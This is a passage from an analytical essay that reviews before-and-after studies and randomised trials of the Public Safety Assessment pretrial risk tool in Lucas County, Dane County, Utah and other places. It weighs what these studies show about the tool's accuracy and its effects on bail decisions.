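Lucas County (2025) lists two other changes in 2015, a new policy for releases under the court order and supervision by risk level. APPR's *Lucas County* describes a much broader overhaul that began that year:

- Police officers trained in crisis intervention and sent more people to drug or mental health treatment instead of arresting them.
- Pretrial staff gained the power to release some people at booking, such as low scorers charged with nonviolent misdemeanours.
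- The public defender's office led an effort to settle suitable cases at the first hearing.
- The county sent more court reminders and used more electronic monitoring.
- A team met every week to look for people in jail whom the county could release.

Several of these changes could reduce missed court dates even if the scores were useless. For example, the share of cases that ended at the first appearance rose from 8 to 17 percent, and defendants in those cases had no later hearings to miss.

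The people who reached the jail were also different. Annual bookings fell from about 7,800 before 2015 to 6,200 afterwards, and the share that included a felony charge rose from 31 to 40 percent. Felony bookings therefore stayed at roughly 2,400 to 2,500 a year, and the whole reduction was in less serious cases. It is hard to tell how this affected the failure rates. Felony cases last longer, which gives people more time to fail. But diverting people with drug or mental health problems, who may miss court often, would remove them from the jail's records and could lower the rates.

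The second team estimated that the county had nearly 3,350 fewer failures to appear over the four years after adoption. Most of that reduction came from the fall in bookings. If the share of released people who missed court had stayed at 30 percent, the county would still have had about 2,100 fewer failures because it booked and released fewer people. Some people whom police no longer took to jail may also have missed court, but a study of jail bookings would not count them.

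The second team wrote in a heading of its summary that release rates "do not decrease", but in the text below it reported a statistically significant fall from 86 to 80 percent. The team probably meant "do not increase", which is how it describes its regression results in the same passage.

The team suggests that the release rate fell because the county booked fewer people. This could explain part of the fall, but not all of it. If police stop booking people whom judges would have released anyway, the people still booked are those judges are less likely to release. But even if judges would have released all of the roughly 1,600 people a year who were no longer booked, the rate would have dropped only to about 82 percent. The number of people not released also rose, from about 1,090 a year to about 1,250.

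APPR writes that fewer people were in jail before trial after the reforms, even though the release rate was lower. Both could be true if APPR means the number in jail on a given day, which also depends on how long people stay. The county has made no emergency releases since June 2018.

Several of Lucas County's reforms depended on the PSA. Staff used the scores to decide whom to release at booking, how closely to supervise people and which jailed defendants to reconsider. A ready-made score that every agency accepted may have made these changes easier, though another tool might have worked equally well. The PSA's accuracy has to be measured separately, and its AUCs in Lucas County were fair to good.

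### Mecklenburg County and New Jersey

The research organisation MDRC used an *interrupted time series*, a stronger method than comparing the averages before and after a reform. Researchers extend the trend from before the reform and compare it with what happened afterwards. If bail use was already falling by a percentage point a year, they do not attribute that decline to the reform. The method still cannot separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time.

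Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which contains Charlotte, switched from Virginia's pretrial tool to the PSA in June 2014. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) studied 93,950 cases there. Among people arrested in December 2014, 40 percent had money bail set, compared with the 51 percent predicted from the earlier trend.

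But the largest change came before anyone had calculated a PSA score. People arrested in the county first see a magistrate, and staff prepare a PSA report only for those still in jail after that hearing. The magistrates' decisions left 57 percent of people detained, compared with a predicted 73 percent. Redcross and colleagues think training and a change in the court's culture probably influenced the magistrates.

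The researchers looked for an effect of the PSA report itself in domestic violence cases, in which only a judge may set the terms of release. Judges in these cases saw the PSA, and magistrates had not already released the easier defendants. The judges set money bail in 51 percent of cases, compared with a predicted 54 percent, and released 39 percent on recognizance, compared with a predicted 36 percent. The differences were small, but domestic violence cases are unusual, and the judges had already been using another risk tool for three years.

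The county released more people without a clear rise in missed court dates or new charges. Among the December defendants, 19.2 percent missed court, compared with a predicted 18.5 percent, and 27.7 percent faced new charges before their case ended, 2.4 percentage points above the prediction. Redcross and colleagues treat both differences as no detectable effect. They did not report statistical significance because the earlier data varied too much from month to month, so a modest rise in new charges remains possible.

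They also caution that only a randomised trial could show whether the PSA caused the changes. The foundation, Arnold Ventures, was less careful, writing in *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* that the reform "led to" less money bail and more releases, with no increase in new crime.

New Jersey made even more changes at once. On 1 January 2017 it nearly abolished money bail, adopted the PSA and a decision-making framework, allowed judges to detain people without bail, created a monitoring programme and set time limits for trials. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) evaluated these reforms for MDRC, with foundation funding, in a companion report with the same main title.

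In July 2017, arrests were 12.5 percent below the trend and the number of people held for ten days or more was 36 percent below. The reduction in arrests was entirely in minor charges. The PSA could have contributed, because New Jersey police calculate a preliminary score before asking for a warrant that would put someone in jail. But the reforms also made warrants slower to obtain, and police in Newark were cutting back on stop-and-frisk under a federal agreement. The results were similar when the researchers left out the county that contains Newark.

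Anderson and colleagues did not yet have results on missed court dates or new arrests. According to APPR, New Jersey's courts reported that both rates stayed virtually the same after the reforms as a whole, although judges released more people. The courts also reported that the number of people in custody fell from 15,006 in 2012 to 7,937 in 2019, but that comparison starts more than four years before New Jersey adopted the PSA.

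### Other comparisons

APPR writes that most places adopted the PSA together with other reforms, so studies of those places "have not isolated the impact of the PSA on pretrial outcomes".

In Yakima County, Washington, Claire Brooker compared 250 cases from before a set of reforms with 250 from after. The release rate rose from 53 to 73 percent, with no statistically significant change in court appearance or public safety. But only about 130 people in the first group and 180 in the second were released, so if the failure rate in the first group was around 20 percent, a rise of 9 percentage points could have gone undetected.

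In Cook County, Illinois, James Austin and Wendy Naro-Ware compared the 15 months before reforms in 2017 with the 15 months after. Releases in felony cases rose from 72 to 81 percent, and about 83 percent of released people stayed free of arrest in both periods. This suggests that releasing more people did not raise the arrest rate among them, but it reveals little about the effect of adopting the PSA, because the county had adopted it in 2015 and judges probably had the scores in both periods.

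The most recent study of Lucas County, *The Impact of Jail Reduction Strategies on Community Safety* (Butcher, Cissner and Jensen, 2026), also covers New Orleans. Both places took part in the MacArthur Foundation's Safety and Justice Challenge, a programme to reduce jail populations. In Lucas County, the estimated chance that a booked person would be booked again for a felony within a year was 17.5 percent in 2015, about the same in 2017, and 12.8 percent in 2022. Here too, the comparison starts after the county began using the PSA, so the fall cannot be an effect of adopting it.

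The researchers also looked for a change in monthly bookings after the PSA took effect, which they dated to 2016. Leaving out data after 2020, they estimated a fall of 71 bookings a month. They describe this as a small effect, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 196 to a rise of 53. It is also unclear how the PSA would reduce bookings in Lucas County, where staff use it after police bring someone to jail.

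New Orleans adopted the PSA in 2018. The estimated chance of a new felony booking within a year was 22.6 percent for people booked in 2017, 28.1 percent in 2019 and 6.3 percent in 2021. The PSA could therefore appear to have increased crime or prevented most of it, depending on which later year is compared with 2017. The pandemic had also reduced arrests and bookings by 2021. Butcher and colleagues did not have PSA scores for both places, and they acknowledge that they cannot link the changes to any single reform.

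### Effects that fade in Kentucky

Effects on release may also be temporary. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), Megan Stevenson studied a 2011 Kentucky law that made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. According to APPR, judges released more low-risk people without money bail but fewer high-risk people, so the overall release rate rose only slightly, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law.

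The PSA did not cause the early increase. Kentucky was still using its older 12-item tool when the law passed and did not switch to the PSA until July 2013, around the time the increase had worn off. Stevenson's results do show that a study of the first year or two after a court starts relying on a risk tool can record a change that does not last. In Lucas County, the early figures instead understated the later release rate, which was lowest just after adoption, at 70 percent, and later rose above 80 percent.

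Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, when the risk predictions given to judges stayed the same but the recommendations based on them changed. The change in recommendations alone altered judges' decisions. A before-and-after study therefore cannot separate the effect of the PSA's scores from the effect of the recommendations that come with them.

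## Randomised trials of showing judges the PSA

Dane County, Wisconsin, which contains Madison, also adopted the PSA while making other reforms. It cut the median wait between booking and the first hearing from 64.5 to 47.7 hours, started text reminders, stopped requiring everyone on release to take drug tests, and used citations instead of arrests more often. The county gave court officials the scores in only half of its cases, chosen more or less at random. The other reforms affected both halves, so any later difference between them should be due to the PSA or to chance. A before-and-after study could not have separated the PSA's effect from those of the other reforms.

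### Even and odd case numbers

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab designed the trial with the county. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. From May 2017 to the end of 2019, staff scored eligible people who were still in jail at the time of their first hearing. They gave printouts of the results to the commissioner who ran the hearing, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer only if the case number was even. The clerk's office assigned the numbers as charges came in, so whether a number was even had nothing to do with the person's risk.

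The printout contained the scores, the violence flag, the record they were based on, and a recommendation from the Decision-Making Framework (DMF), the forerunner of the release matrix. The trial therefore tested the effect of showing judges all of this, not just the scores.

The commissioner mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail. Defendants released on a signature bond paid nothing upfront and owed money only if they broke its terms, and even then the county rarely collected it. Those given cash bail had to deposit the full amount to get out, because Wisconsin bans commercial bail bonds. Officials considered the state's procedure for outright detention too burdensome, so they used high cash bail instead. Each hearing lasted about three to seven minutes.

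Concern about race was one of the county's reasons for reform. Campaigners cited figures showing that 48 percent of people in its jail were Black, compared with 5 or 6 percent of its residents.

### Bail decisions changed, but outcomes did not

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, after following cases for two years. The printouts moved judges' decisions modestly towards the recommendations. High scorers got cash bail more often, and low scorers less often, than people with similar scores in cases where the judge did not see a printout. The table shows the decisions for people with a new-arrest score of 5.

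| Decision at a new-arrest score of 5 | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

Police made a new arrest in 28 percent of cases with a printout and 27 percent of those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant difference in missed court dates, new violent arrests, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

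The trial was large enough to rule out a big reduction in new arrests. Its first 12 months covered 2,262 arrests. At that pace, the full 30 months would have covered about 5,650, giving a margin of error of roughly 2.3 percentage points on the difference in the rate of new arrests. The results would then be consistent with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 3.

Time in jail did not change, perhaps partly because most of the extra cash bail at a score of 5 was for $500 or less, which many people can pay. The printouts also had much more effect on who got cash bail than on how many people got it. In interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the commissioner set cash bail in 25.2 percent of cases without a printout and 25.6 percent of cases with one.

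### What the null result says about accuracy

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any effect, and call both of them their best guesses.

The first is that the PSA separated risk poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high FTA scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The results for arrests were similar. This would make Dane County an exception, since validation studies elsewhere have mostly found fair to good accuracy. The cases without printouts are an unusually good test, because staff scored them but the scores could not influence the commissioner. In their summary, Danser and colleagues do not report these cases separately or give an AUC, which makes Dane County hard to compare with other places.

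The second explanation is that the choice of bail hardly affected what people did. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of people would fail under one bail decision but not another, for example on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. Nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, so this estimate relies on statistical assumptions. It measures the effect of setting bail, which many people pay, so it does not show that jail prevents few arrests.

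If the 5 percent figure is roughly right, the trial had little chance of finding an effect. In the interim data, the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without a printout and 75.5 percent with one. If the printouts changed 6 decisions in every 100, and 5 percent of the people affected behaved differently as a result, the PSA would have altered the behaviour of 3 people in 1,000. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of cases to detect that reliably.

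So the null result is weak evidence about the PSA's accuracy. For a risk score to reduce missed court dates, the commissioner has to learn something new from it and act on it, and that action has to change what the person does. Even an accurate score won't reduce missed court dates if any of these steps fails. In Dane County, the commissioner may not have learned anything new from the score, because the commissioner could look up court records on a computer during the hearing and the prosecutor usually had a summary of the person's record.

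The result is much stronger evidence against the claim that showing officials the PSA will improve pretrial outcomes. Outcomes did not improve in Dane County, where the researchers thought the county had implemented the tool well. Marie VanNostrand, one of the PSA's designers, led the team that trained the county's staff.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A trial can also show whether the commissioner made fewer mistakes with the PSA. The commissioner can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or by demanding cash from someone who would have come anyway. Only the first kind of mistake is visible in the records, because nobody knows how a person with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

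Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this problem by using the similarity between the two halves of a randomised trial, which contain nearly the same mix of people. Suppose the results for each 100 people were as follows.

| Per 100 people | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, came to court | 60 | 62 |
| Signature bond, missed court | 15 | 13 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 25 |

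1. Mistakes of the first kind fall from 15 to 13.
2. Some unknown number of people in each group would come to court on a signature bond. Because of the randomisation, that number is about the same in both groups. Call it 80.
3. Without the PSA, 60 of those 80 got signature bonds, so the other 20 got cash bail they did not need. With the PSA, the figure is 80 − 62 = 18.
4. If the unknown number were 70 instead of 80, the figures would be 10 and 8. The difference is 2 either way.

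The PSA therefore prevents 4 mistakes per 100 people in this example, although nobody knows how many mistakes there were in total.

The researchers applied this method to 1,891 first arrests from the interim data. They found no significant change in either kind of mistake, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. They also found no clear sign that the commissioner was good at judging when to overrule the recommendation. They present these results as an illustration of the method because the data covered only about 40 percent of the trial's cases.

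The method assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues think the trial's design guarantees this, but Greiner and colleagues describe two reasons to doubt it. First, the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when announcing a decision, with the defendant in the room. Second, when the commissioner referred someone for supervision without setting a level, staff used the level on the printout if there was one and their own judgement if not. If supervision differed between the two groups, the number of people who would come to court on a signature bond may have differed too. The final report's simple comparison of outcomes does not need this assumption.

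### If the court had simply followed the recommendation

No group in the trial had its bail set by the DMF, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate how well it would have done because they knew what it recommended in every case. When the DMF agreed with the commissioner, both made the same mistake or neither did, so those cases don't affect the comparison between them. When the DMF recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, the records show whether the person needed the cash bail. The cases where the DMF recommended a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail are harder to judge. They made up 9.4 percent of cases without a printout and 7.4 percent of cases with one, and for these the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results.

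The researchers found that following every DMF recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. In the half of cases where the commissioner received no printout, the DMF recommended cash bail in 36.5 percent, while the commissioner set it in 25.2 percent.

Whether the recommendations would have produced more mistakes in total depends on the outcome and on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent arrests, they did worse even if an unnecessary cash bail counts only about a third as much as a violent arrest. For missed court dates, the researchers report significantly more mistakes overall in the paper's introduction, but when they weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other, they find a clear disadvantage only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

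The result for violence is less damning than it sounds. Only 5 percent of people in the sample had a new violent arrest, so by this measure a court that gave everyone a signature bond would have scored better than both the commissioner and the DMF. The DMF also took account of missed court dates and other arrests, so judging it on violence alone is unfair.

More importantly, this analysis tests Dane County's recommendations, not the PSA's scores. If the county had rewritten the DMF to recommend cash bail only for people with the highest scores, there would have been fewer unnecessary cash bails, but the scores and their AUCs would have been the same. The analysis does show that a county should not assume its own table improves on the judgement of the people using it.

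The researchers also looked for the cases where showing the PSA would help most. Their best rule, showing it only when the violence flag was on and both scores were fairly high, reduced mistaken decisions about new arrests by 1 in 100. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model now far behind the best ones, and asked it to set bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail.

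### One commissioner and half the scores

Jason Hanson, the commissioner who conducted most of the hearings, told the researchers that he got better at guessing the scores he could not see as he became used to the PSA. If he acted on those guesses, the PSA influenced his decisions in both groups of the trial, so the difference between the groups understates its effect.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise a broader version of this problem. A judge who sees scores in only half of cases may treat them differently from a judge who always sees them. In one of their models, judges like to be consistent, so they follow a tool more often if they see it more often. Suppose following every recommendation would add 20 cash bails per 100 people, and a judge follows 40 percent of recommendations when the tool appears in half of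 cases but 60 percent when it appears in all of them. The trial would measure an increase of 8 cash bails per 100 people, but using the tool in every case would add 12.

The trial could also overstate the effect of showing judges a score in every case. If judges can cope with only so many high-risk warnings, they may start ignoring them when every case has a score. When Raji and Liu simulated judges using the Dane County data, the way they divided the scores among the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but very little for white men.

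These simulations show what would happen if judges behaved as the models assume, but they don't establish that Hanson behaved that way. An earlier analysis of the trial found no significant evidence that one case affected the next. Raji and Liu reply that its test was based on the order of cases, so it could not detect a habit that a judge had formed after seeing scores in half of them.

One proposed design would give some judges the scores in every case and other judges none. This was hardly possible in Dane County, where one person heard most of the cases. It would also need many judges, because with only two, researchers could not separate the effect of the PSA from a difference in how strict the judges were.

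### The Utah trial

Utah ran a similar trial in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber Counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from it. The researchers randomised people instead of cases, so someone whose first case came with a PSA would have one in any later case too.

Utah's judges made the first decision about release from a file, without a hearing. They read the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, could search the person's record online, and saw the PSA in half of cases. Defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score, which avoided one of the problems in the Dane County trial. The Utah trial excluded people with out-of-state records that the state's software could not read, so it did not test the PSA on some of the people whose records are hardest to score.

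Here the judges were harsher than the recommendations. The table shows each combination's share of the cases in its half, and the share of people who had a new arrest within two years. The figures in the bottom row, and the two shares above them, can be calculated from the others.

| Judge's decision and recommendation | Without the PSA: cases | New arrest | With the PSA: cases | New arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
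| Released without bail, as recommended | 13.3% | 9.8% | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| Released without bail, against the recommendation | 5.0% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 52.7% | 14.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 29.0% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| All cases | 100% | 16.2% | 100% | 17.1% |

When judges did not see the PSA, they granted release without bail to only a fifth of the 66 percent of people for whom the DMF would have recommended it. When they saw the PSA, they granted it to 28 percent of the people for whom the DMF recommended it. Overall, the share of people released without bail rose from 18.3 to 23.6 percent, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

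Imai and colleagues do not report the overall effect on new arrests or missed court dates, but their figures imply a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in new arrests, with a margin of error of about 1.5. As in Dane County, showing judges the PSA changed their decisions without clearly changing new arrests. A defender of the PSA can fairly call the Utah result a success, since judges became more lenient, more people avoided cash bail, and arrests rose by at most a couple of percentage points.

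The table also contains some evidence about accuracy. Among people to whom judges gave cash bail without seeing the PSA, police later arrested 23.1 percent of those for whom the DMF recommended bail and 14.0 percent of those for whom it recommended release. Among people released without bail, the figures were 17.4 and 9.8 percent. The recommendations therefore contained information about risk that the judges' decisions did not reflect. Some of that information may come from the charges the DMF considers rather than the scores.

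### Risk scores and triage scores

Danser and colleagues' second explanation points to a limit that even a more accurate risk score would have. Imai and colleagues argue that a score like the PSA predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, but that a judge needs to know what difference an intervention would make.

Suppose two people each have a 40 percent chance of arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would reduce the first person's chance to 15 percent and leave the second person's at 40. A perfectly accurate risk score would be the same for both, but a judge would have a reason to set bail only for the first.

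The researchers divide defendants into four types:

- **Safe:** not arrested under either decision.
- **Preventable:** arrested only if released without bail.
- **Backlash:** arrested only if the judge sets cash bail, for instance because a spell in jail cost the person a job.
- **Hopeless:** arrested under either decision.

A risk score groups the preventable and the hopeless together, since police would arrest both if the court released them without bail. A *triage score*, as the researchers call it, would instead estimate a person's chance of being each type. The court would then decide how much weight to give each result, such as the harm of an arrest or the regret of setting bail for a safe person, and choose the decision with the best expected result.

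Imai and colleagues set out this framework but do not build a triage score. They use it to compare the decisions Utah's judges made with and without the PSA. Decisions made with the PSA were more lenient, so they look better the more harm a person attributes to cash bail itself. With other values, the comparison is unclear or favours the decisions made without the PSA.

The argument is sound, but a useful triage score would be hard to build. Nobody observes which type a person is, because each person gets only one decision. To estimate what judges' decisions would have led to, the researchers assume that they have all the information the judges used. That is plausible in Utah, where they had the files and used a language model to account for the text of the police officers' statements, but it would be much less plausible in a court with live hearings.

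Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of people in Dane County respond to bail. If that is right, a score that tried to identify them would have the same problem as the violence flag, because most of the people it picked would be people who don't respond to bail.

### Why judges depart from the recommendations

In a 2018 survey summarised by APPR, 79 percent of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informed their decisions. Of the judges, lawyers and pretrial officers surveyed, 61 percent said they often agreed with the DMF's recommendation.

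The trials suggest that the PSA influences judges less than those answers imply. A judge can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70 percent of the time when he could not see it, and showing it to him raised that rate by less than 6 percentage points. Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. In December 2019, the researchers asked him how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on outcomes, and he said he would be "astonished".

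His account also helps explain why he often departed from the recommendation. He looked first at the FTA score and the missed court dates behind it, then at whether the person had a pending case, and finally at the new-arrest score. Wisconsin law let him base the amount of bail only on what would get the person back to court, so the risk of violence mattered less to that decision. He paid little attention to the flag, which he thought too coarse. He also suspected that the DMF reflected a hurried local debate more than evidence. As he understood it, the county's list of violent offences included shoving someone but not firing a gun into a building.

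Nicholas McNamara, a judge who reviewed bail later in the case, also ignored the flag, because he did not know how staff calculated it. Few of the county's other judges looked at the printouts in these reviews.

Another reason is that judges consider different factors from those in the PSA. According to APPR's summary of *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2018), judges feel a tension between the PSA's statistics and their habit of assessing risk by learning about a person's life and how much blame that person deserves. This fits what judges told Yacoby and colleagues in interviews.

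When Dane County's commissioner departed from the DMF's recommendation, it was usually to be more lenient, while Utah's judges were much harsher than recommended. Each place writes its own recommendations, so a high rate of departure may be due to a stubborn judge, a badly designed table, or facts that the PSA leaves out.

### Unfinished trials and a missing result

The Harvard team also started trials in two Iowa counties in 2018, Polk (which includes Des Moines) in January and Linn (which includes Cedar Rapids) in July. The foundation asked for a report by that December, although the researchers had warned that credible results would take three to four years. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues delivered the report, *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (2018), but declined to endorse its figures.

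Their main reason was that too few cases had finished, and those that had were unusual. In Linn County, only 234 of 607 cases had closed, and cases that close within months probably involve lighter charges and shorter records. They had also worked in haste and had to replace the report within three weeks to correct problems in the data. They found no credible evidence that the PSA had changed anything in either direction, and asked the counties to let the trials finish. No final results seem to have been published.

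Dane County ended randomisation seven months before the trial's interim report and four years before its final one. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible people in custody from 3 January 2020.

Arnold Ventures deserves credit for supporting trials that could have shown its tool didn't work. It paid for Dane County's first scoring staff, brought the Harvard team to Iowa and helped fund the Utah analysis. But in July 2026, APPR listed neither the Dane County trial nor the Utah one on its research page. The Utah paper was only a few weeks old, but Dane County's final results had been out for two and a half years. APPR did list three validation studies by the same Harvard team, and it described research to isolate the PSA's effect as still under way. An official relying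 on that page to decide whether to adopt the PSA would not have learned that a randomised trial had already found no effect on outcomes.
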